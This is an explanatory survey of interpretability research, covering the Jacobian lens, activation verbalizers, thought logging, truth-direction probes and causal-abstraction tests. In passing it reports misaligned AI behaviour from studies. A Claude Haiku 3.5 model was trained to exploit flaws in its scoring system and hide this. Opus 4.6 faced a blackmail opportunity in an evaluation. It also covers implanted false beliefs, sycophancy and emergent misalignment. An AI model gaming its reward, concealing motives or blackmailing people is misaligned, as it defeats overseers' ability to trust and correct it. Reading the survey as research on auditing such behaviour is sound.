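The Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because the lens finds directions by their effect on what the model says.

A better test starts with directions that don't come from the lens. The researchers recorded the activations that followed the request "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping just this part put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping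 the remainder, scaled to the same size. A model therefore seems able to report only a small part of what it represents about a concept.

The same part also carries reasoning steps that the model does not write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appeared in the lens, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

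Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has an answer. This makes it less likely that the swap changes the answer directly because the direction for "spider" already contains some of "eight". The outside reviewers find this argument convincing, though on some prompts in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well.

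The researchers compare these representations to the global workspace, a proposal in neuroscience that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Their best evidence for the comparison is that some tasks depend on the lens directions while others do not. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word can appear in the lens even when the model is not using it for the task.

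### Making the lens more reliable

The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It can also name only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by deriving a direction for each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation.

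*J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the older logit lens did better on one measure in all 11 layers tested. The replication used at most 150 text sequences instead of the original 1,000, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. The failure may therefore be weak evidence about Claude, but the Anthropic researchers do not know how the workspace depends on a model's size.

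In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. The original lens gives every token the same weight in the average, although some produce very noisy Jacobians. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and combines them using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also filters out spurious tokens and calculates the Jacobians using a method from the R-lens, another refinement, which gives clearer readings in early layers. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, the J++ lens found the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original or the R-lens. It still uses one table per layer, so it is also limited to single tokens.

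### What the translator already knows

Suppose a describing model correctly identifies an activation as being about the United States and the currency as the dollar. Both facts may have come from the activation, or the model may have got only "United States" from it and supplied the currency from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) investigated this second possibility before the methods above appeared. Privileged information here means information that can be obtained from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

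They first repeated tests from earlier research about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A describer trained on one of the datasets that Karvonen and colleagues later used averaged 64% when given activations from Llama 3.1. The ordinary Llama model, given the original text instead of activations, also averaged 64%. They then trained another model to recover the text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text worked about as well as using the describer, so a describer could succeed by reconstructing the text and answering from that.

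In the next experiment, Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies of them and trained only the target model on these. When a person's country matched what their name suggested, the describer named it correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. With fantasy names and attributes, the describer's accuracy was 0% on every kind of question, although the target model had learned the facts.

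Finally, they taught the fantasy facts to the describer but not to the target model. A faithful describer should have found nothing to report, but this one gave the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. Even so, the describer could guess from that list only because of its own training.

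Li and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments used models with about 8 billion weights and mainly tested question answering. Newer describers do somewhat better. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled test, oracles got about 14% right on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle that found Gemma's secret words had never learned them either, and they were not in the prompts. So describers can read some information that exists only in the target model, but they often fail.

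*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives similar evidence for natural language autoencoders. The researchers applied verbalizers trained on ordinary models, unchanged, to versions trained to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Some of these could still have been guesses based on the hints. For example, a verbalizer that recovered a remark about the night sky could easily produce "moon".

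This weakens one of the most impressive results for autoencoders. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws from fake research documents. AI agents then tried to find out why it behaved oddly. With a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without one. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned from the fake documents too. We therefore cannot be sure that the description came from the activation it was supposed to describe rather than from the verbalizer's own weights. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has a hidden motive.

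### One question, three kinds of mistake

For the question about the animal that spins webs, a natural language autoencoder might mislead a researcher by describing the state as part of a quiz about tarantulas. The description would have the right theme but the wrong detail, and the reconstruction might still be excellent because "tarantula" points the reconstructor towards spiders. A researcher could check whether tarantulas also appear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

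If we asked an activation oracle which insect the model was representing, it might answer "ant" even if the model was representing no insect, because the question implies that there is one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is better evidence for this reason. An oracle is also of little use when nobody has thought of the right question. For example, researchers probably would not have thought to ask whether the model represented an English-speaking user as Russian.

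The Jacobian lens does not use a second model to write descriptions, so there is no such model to invent details such as a tarantula. It might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the words are connected. The researcher has to turn them into a sentence, and may read more into them than the model represents. The review also expects false positives, and recommends using the lens to form hypotheses. One commenter tested whether the lens could detect a model secretly following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, not far above the 0.690 scored by a program that only counted words.

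Each method can also miss things. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed length, it broke them in about the right place, so it must have kept track of the length. But no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked about the length. An autoencoder's descriptions can depend on the layer. For the model with the hidden motive, the descriptions mentioned the scoring system when the researchers used a layer just before the middle, but not one two-thirds of the way through.

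The two methods also differ in how much computation they require. The lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, so researchers can apply it to every token. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test. The autoencoder revealed this suspicion less often than reading the model's own words would have, apparently because few of the 50 sampled tokens came from the sentences that expressed it.

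## Reading beliefs and goals as well as concepts

When a feature that represents tests is active as a language model reads a request, the model might believe that it is being tested, assume so for the sake of argument, have the goal of being tested, or represent that the request is *not* a test. These four states involve the same concept but could lead to different behaviour, so a researcher can predict little about what the model will do from the active feature alone.

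Philosophers call states such as belief and desire propositional attitudes. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "this is a test", and an attitude is the stance a system takes towards it. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that understanding a network requires finding its attitudes as well as its concepts.

### Why concepts are not enough

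The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand why a system acts as it does, we need to know its goals and how it takes the world to be.
2. The concepts that are active in a system do not determine which proposition it represents.
3. The proposition does not determine which attitude the system has towards it.
4. So we need to know the system's propositional attitudes.

For the second premise, Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". For the third, he says that a system that believes banks often refuse loans to members of some group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

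The first premise is easier to dispute, because anyone with a network's weights can predict its outputs by running it. Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict better, but replies that they can be too complicated for people to follow, do not give the system's reasons, and may miss what different systems have in common. For example, two chess programs with entirely different code might both move a threatened queen because each aims to win and expects to lose the queen otherwise. He claims only that attitudes give us one useful kind of explanation among several.

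Chalmers places this project within interpretability by making three divisions:

- In behavioural interpretability, researchers study a system's inputs and outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, they study its internal mechanisms.
- Mechanistic work can be algorithmic, which means finding the procedures a system follows, or representational, which means finding what its internal states stand for.
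- Representational work can be conceptual, looking for concepts such as "cat" or "Golden Gate Bridge", or propositional, looking for attitudes such as the belief that the bridge is large.

Representational interpretability is close to what Davies and Khakzar call semantic interpretation. Most of the research on neurons, directions and learned features has been about concepts.

### Interpreting Karl

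Philosophers had already considered how to do this for people. In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, a task he called radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter has only the facts about a person's behaviour. In his 1974 reply, David Lewis imagined a subject named Karl and gave the interpreter all the physical facts about him, including what happens in his brain.

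Different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour. If Karl takes an umbrella, he may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. Davidson and Lewis therefore both rely on a principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that Davidson's interpreter assumes most of a person's beliefs are true. Lewis's interpreter also allows for mistakes that we would have made with Karl's evidence and training.

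The difference in evidence matters for a case like Block's conversation machine, which takes its replies from a stored list. Davidson's interpreter would have no reason to treat the machine differently from a person who typed the same replies, while Lewis's interpreter would find the list.

Lewis admitted that nobody could do this for a real person, because nobody knows enough about a person's brain. Researchers with full access to a network are much closer to his interpreter's position. Their version of the task, which Chalmers calls computational interpretation, is to work out the network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, behaviour and history, together with relevant facts about its environment.

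A full record is not enough, because the interpreter also needs a theory of what gives a state its content. Some philosophers hold interpretationism, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes as the view that people have beliefs and desires because these explain well what they do and would do, whatever their inner workings. On this view, two networks that would behave identically in every situation must have the same beliefs and desires. An interpretationist can still use a network's internals to help work out what it would do in untested situations.

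### What a thought log would record

Chalmers's main practical proposal is thought logging, in which a second system would list a network's attitudes over time. In his example, the log of a chess program starts with the goal of winning. It then records the judgment, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, followed by the goal of making that move and the move itself. An entry therefore needs an attitude, a proposition, a time and often a degree, much as Lewis suggested for Karl.

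Ideally, the log would also show which earlier attitudes led to each new one, and by what mechanism. Without the mechanisms, two chess programs could have the same log even if one searched thousands of positions and the other recognised a familiar pattern.

No log could list every belief, because someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or today is Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time, and leaving out dispositional ones, which are inactive but available. For example, a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. In a network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones.

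This restriction would make the log shorter, but the log could then omit what an auditor most wants to know. The version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about flaws in its scoring system stored that information in its weights, and a log of active states might not include it until a prompt made it relevant. Chalmers also suggests searching for all the attitudes that meet some criterion, but the auditor would have to choose the right criterion.

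Chalmers does not think any current method is close to producing such a log. Probes can detect whole propositions, such as whether there is a black piece on square e4 of an Othello board. When researchers changed a network's activations from "black on e4" to "white on e4", the network chose moves that suited a white piece. He takes this as good evidence that the network has an attitude about the board. However, each probe covers only one proposition, and researchers need examples where they know whether that proposition is true.

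Feng and colleagues (2024) partly overcame this by training separate probes for names, for countries, and for which name belongs with which country. Together, the probes could produce claims such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method still works only for the kinds of claim that researchers have prepared for. It is also unclear how to extend probes from beliefs to goals, because researchers would need examples of networks whose goals they already knew.

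Sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding attitudes that nobody expected. Chalmers discusses one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. A program could log the active features at every token, but the result would mostly be a list of concepts. Some features might not even represent concepts. One was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a model can flatter someone without representing the concept of flattery. Later natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences, though many of their specific claims are false.

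Written reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in words before answering, already consists of propositions and sometimes includes explicit goals and probabilities. Chalmers worries mainly that it may misrepresent the process that produced the answer. It is also likely to omit important attitudes, and it is little help with systems that do not reason in words.

### Four standards for belief

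Before logging a belief, we need to know what would make an internal state count as one. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot receive the winnings and may not want them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation of truth, a mechanism that marks claims as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

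- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right about claims where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: they fit together logically. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the marks works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the marks in deciding what to output.

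Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence is not enough either, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" could pass the same logical checks as a representation of "this is true".

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If a model tracked truth in a different way for every subject, researchers could not use what they learned about cities to find out what it believes about anything else. Use is the hardest requirement to test, because behaviour depends on more than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help a model to deceive people as well as to inform them. They suggest asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain,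 while changing its internal mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommended the newspaper, this would be evidence that it uses the mark.

### Testing a truth direction

The best-known candidate for such a representation is a truth direction, along which a model's activations for true statements differ from those for false ones. Researchers find it with a linear probe, and it is very accurate on simple facts. *Social Priors* (2026) took a direction learned from statements about cities and translations, along with their negations, and tested it on new statements in 15 versions of one model. The median score was 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that accepted 1% of the false statements, however, the direction typically recognised only half of the true ones.

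Coherence is harder to achieve. Herrmann and Levinstein tested earlier probes trained on statements without the word "not". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated statements.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether probes fail on negated sentences depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of a Llama model, the probes scored close to 0, meaning they were almost always wrong, but they worked well in the middle layers.

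A simplified example with two directions explains this. The first is a general truth direction, where true statements are positive and false ones negative. The second does the same for ordinary statements but reverses for negated ones. Suppose the second has twice the effect of the first:

| Statement | Activations | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 |
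| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −2) | −1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −2) | 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements learns the direction (1, 2), which gets both negated statements wrong. If the general direction had twice the effect of the reversing one, the same training would give (2, 1), and the reading for "Paris is not in Spain" would be 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, which is correctly positive. Poulis and colleagues found such a shift, with the reversing direction dominating in early layers and the general one by the middle layers.

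The evidence is mixed on whether models represent different kinds of truth in the same way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. However, they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Some of these may not have been lies, since the model could have been persuaded. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction exists, although training on one kind of truth may not find it.

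Poulis and colleagues found another limit with claims that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on the longer lists, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations contained some information about the right answer, but not in the direction the first probe had learned. The wording around a statement can also change the truth direction. Asking the model whether a simple fact was correct made this direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that irrelevant context also moved statements noticeably along such directions.

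The evidence is weakest on whether models use the truth directions found in their activations. Ying and colleagues pushed a small Llama model's activations along different truth directions while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average. The general direction, which was best for reading truth across subjects, lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction may have done worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. *Truth-value judgment in language models* offers some evidence that models do use truth directions, because moving a premise along one also moved related claims.

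### Saying something and believing it

A truth direction might still help to distinguish what a model believes from what it merely says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false. They scaled the probe's readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training a Llama model on answers in character raised the readings for these false claims by only 0.05. When the researchers made the model assert such a claim and then challenged it, the model defended the claim 14% of the time.

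A more thorough method of character training raised the readings by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to bad behaviour in many other areas. Its readings for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it defended false claims 56% of the time. A larger rise in readings therefore did not mean that the model defended claims more often, though the claims also differed between these tests. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

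Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to rely on a probe alone in *Believe It or Not*. They tried to implant false facts in a Llama model, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. With a persuasive prompt, the model used most of the false facts in practical tasks, and ordinary truth probes classified most of them as true. But the model often abandoned them when another model argued against them. Training it on 40,000 invented documents consistent with a false fact made the implanted facts much more stable, except for the least plausible ones.

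One model was trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. A log entry that recorded only that the model believed the law, or that it did not, would be misleading. For answers that depend on the prompt, Chalmers suggests the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of in-between believing, where someone has no definite belief but may have one relative to a context.

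### Objections to attributing attitudes

Some people object that networks cannot believe or want anything because they have no minds. Shanahan (2024) takes a more moderate position in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He thinks that belief is closely connected to behaviour, and that a bare language model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He finds the word "belief" increasingly appropriate as these systems become more sophisticated.

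Chalmers defines generalised propositional attitudes, which a system can have without having a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. Researchers can therefore study a network's goals and its model of the world without first deciding whether it has a mind. But because a thermostat has such attitudes too, finding them in a network would not be evidence that it has a mind.

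A narrower worry is that training rewards a language model for predicting words, not for having true beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a false belief is defective as a belief, so a model's states might represent the world without meeting the minimum requirements for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system can track the truth as a means to another goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track the truth about many things. Language models could therefore have beliefs, but researchers still have to show that particular states meet the requirements.

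Another objection is that "belief" and "desire" are crude everyday categories that may fit networks badly. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have criticised them even as a way of explaining people. Chalmers is willing to replace them with more precise categories, but expects something like goals and models of the world to remain. He also thinks any replacement must keep the principle that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants. If we could predict nothing about a network's behaviour from its supposed goals and beliefs, there would be little reason to call them goals and beliefs.

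Finally, a network may not store its attitudes as separate states. The same weights help to produce answers about Paris, gravity and cakes, so there may be no part of the network that is its belief about Paris. Chalmers replies that a system can have beliefs without being built out of them, and that humans may be such systems. If he is right, an entry in a thought log could be true of the network as a whole without matching any one component. That would make it harder to read the entry from the activations, or to change one belief without affecting others.

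Experiments on editing facts illustrate the difficulty. Meng and colleagues (2022) changed a middle layer of a language model so that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it had acquired a new belief. But Chalmers notes that such a model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

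## How to test whether a reading is true

If someone had asked the model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome only travel questions, their account of what it represented as true would have been convincing but partly wrong.

A reading is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it is true of what the network uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in defining a faithful reading as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was plausible but apparently false. Researchers traced the model and got a different account, which has better evidence even though it sounds odd.

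Sutter and colleagues also point out that a feature has an input side, which is the set of inputs that produce each of its values, and an output side, which is how each value affects the network's answer. Checking that a label predicts activations tests only the input side, while steering tests only the output side. We can test both together by taking a value that a real input produced and checking whether it has the predicted effect elsewhere.

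### Swapping a state between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we claim that one of its internal states represents the sum of the first two. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save that state, which should represent 9. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the same state with the saved one, and let the calculation continue. If the claim is right, the network adds 9 to the remaining 3 and outputs 12 instead of 6.

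This is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which copies a state from one run (the source) into another (the base). Other results would have counted against the claim. An output of 6 would suggest that the state has no effect, 15 that it carries the whole sum, and 9 that it carries only one of the three numbers.

However, an output of 12 doesn't show which two numbers the state carries the sum of. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so the sum of any two would give 12. If the state carried the sum of the last two, for instance, the output would be 11 + 1. To separate these readings, we can put the state from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 10). Our claim that the state carries the sum of the first two numbers now predicts 9 + 10 = 19, while the other two readings predict 12. A useful test therefore needs many pairs of inputs, including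 some for which the rival readings predict different outputs. Researchers report the share of swaps that give the predicted output, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues note that these swaps use only values the network reaches on actual inputs. This avoids one problem with steering, which can push a state to a value no real input would produce, as when we forced the edge detector's unit C to 4.

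### From one swap to an algorithm

The claim about the adding network is part of a larger claim, that the network follows this algorithm:

S = x₁ + x₂

output = S + x₃

We can intervene on the algorithm too. If we set S to 9 while x₃ is 3, the algorithm gives 12, as the network did. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if this agreement holds for every intervention that we can translate from one to the other. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

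τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. In other words, we must get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the resulting states, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

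*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not establish where in the network each variable is. A constructive causal abstraction does, by assigning each variable its own group of units, with no overlap. In the small network that compared two pairs of pictures, the variable for matching faces corresponded to two units in the first hidden layer. The four units in the second hidden layer corresponded to nothing in the procedure. An abstraction can leave out such details as long as its predictions about the remaining variables are right.

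Large networks rarely keep each variable in separate units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and can convert them back. They convert the activations from two runs of the network, swap some of the coordinates, convert back and let the network continue. In a method called distributed alignment search, they train the map so that the network's outputs after a swap match the proposed algorithm's as often as possible. A high rate of matches might then reflect how well the map has learned to produce the right outputs, and be only weak evidence about the network.

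### Tests that an untrained network can pass

We can check a test by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained vectors for individual tokens.

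For each version, they trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text and picked 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the feature.

The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model their scores overlapped. The test could still detect complete nonsense, since scores were close to chance when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

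Labels for a random network can be correct. One feature in an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and its label was about that word. Random weights still turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The label correctly describes what activates the feature, but the network has learned nothing about papers and can't use the feature to predict text. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned any meaning.

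Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained networks from random ones: how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in later layers covered a wider range of tokens in the trained models but stayed tied to one or a few in the random ones. The study does not rule out that autoencoders find something real in trained models. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing any score with the score from a random network. Hewitt and Liang used random tags for a similar purpose when testing probes.

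### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with a flexible enough alignment map, even an untrained network can respond to interchange interventions as an algorithm would. These interventions seem harder to pass by mistake because an untrained network has not learned the algorithm. The study used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

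The map was a neural network that can be run backwards, trained on a million swaps. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, all random, the swaps gave the predicted name 100% of the time. On the task of comparing two pairs, small random networks reached more than 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that some map will fit any algorithm to any network if five conditions hold:

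- It is possible to list all the inputs one after another, as it is for texts.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right outputs for the task.

The proof relies on different inputs producing different activations. After a swap, the mixture of coordinates still identifies both the source and the base input, so the map can convert each mixture into activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm would give. The map works much like the stored list in Block's conversation machine, and the algorithm is in the map, not in the network. The second and third conditions could fail in some networks, but the experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. The experiments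 also go beyond the proof, because the random networks could not do the tasks.

### Simpler maps and new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can turn the coordinates and mix them but cannot store a list of answers. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task had two equivalent procedures:

(p and q) or (q and r)

q and (p or r)

They trained a network to follow the first procedure, using fixed groups of hidden units for "p and q" and "q and r". With a linear map, interchange accuracy was perfect for this procedure and about 75% for the other. When they trained a network to follow the second procedure, accuracy was perfect for the second and about 65% for the first. With a non-linear map, both procedures fit both networks almost perfectly. Restricting the map to be linear therefore identified the correct procedure in the two cases where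 it was known.

The linear map also gave more sensible results during training. The largest Pythia model in the study began to learn the task with the names around step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly along with the model's, while the most flexible map scored almost 100% from the start.

A linear map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, as some models do when they arrange the days of the week in a circle. Researchers who allow only linear maps therefore assume something about how the network represents information, which may be what they wanted to find out. If they allow any map, however, the test becomes uninformative. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and admit that they cannot formally justify their preference for linear maps.

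A second reply is to test the map on new inputs. When the test sentences contained only names that the map had not been trained on, the map for the random network failed. The map for the trained network still worked perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the random network's map had memorised something about the names. The inputs have to be new in the right respect, because the random network had passed earlier tests that used new sentences but names from the training data. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which mappings to accept.

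Even a linear map that works on every input can support a doubtful reading. Network B adds two numbers by computing h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and outputting h₁. Suppose we claim that its hidden layer stores x₁ and x₂ separately and its last step adds them, as in network A. A linear map can recover x₁ as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and x₂ as (h₁ − h₂)/2. The hidden vector is (4, 2) for the input (3, 1) and (5, 5) for the input (5, 0). If we replace x₁ in the first run with x₁ = 5 from the second and keep x₂ = 1, converting back gives the hidden vector (6, 4). B then outputs 6, as the claim predicts, and the claim would pass every other swap of this kind.

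Yet B had already added the two numbers and does not use h₂. The map took information from h₂ and wrote it into a unit that B does use. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. In their example, a language model has an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but connects to nothing. A linear map could combine this neuron with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the gender would then change "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. They report that distributed alignment search also finds parasite features in real models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

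Ordinary outputs are enough to refute the reading about gender, since a competent model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman", but they would not refute the reading of B. That reading is wrong about what B needs, even though it correctly predicts the effect of any change to the hidden layer. B gives the same outputs without h₂, and h₁ alone does not keep x₁ and x₂ apart. A defender could say that nothing is wrong with the reading because its predictions are correct. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied in this way to an earlier version of the objection, arguing that such explanations still let us predict and control the network.

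### Many explanations for one small network

Even if we settle on a type of map, more than one explanation may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. For example, one could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check whether only the first input is 1 and then whether only the second is. The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for explanations.

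They first looked for every circuit, meaning a part of the network that still gave the right answers when the rest was deleted, and found 85. They then looked for logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that matched the activations of each circuit's units. Circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000. Finally, they started from two algorithms and searched for groups of units that passed every interchange test. Both algorithms passed, with 159 ways of matching them to the network.

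The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. In a larger set of networks trained on simple logical tasks, Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a group of units, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

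These totals overstate the conflict somewhat. Several circuits can each be enough to compute the answer, just as an aeroplane may be able to fly on either of its two engines. These explanations conflict only if someone claims that one circuit is the way the network computes the answer. Interpretations that assign different operations to the same units conflict more directly.

The task also offers unusually little evidence for choosing between explanations. Its two inputs are each 0 or 1, so apart from some added noise there are only four combinations on which rival explanations could disagree, and researchers have no new ones to test. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. Richer tasks may therefore reduce the number of rival explanations, but they do not remove the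 problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Preferring the simplest explanation would not have narrowed the choice to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a quite different explanation just because it uses one more unit. They suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. Another option is to accept several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. That seems reasonable if the goal is only to predict outputs, but it is less helpful for deciding which part of the network to change.

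### What it costs to establish a claim

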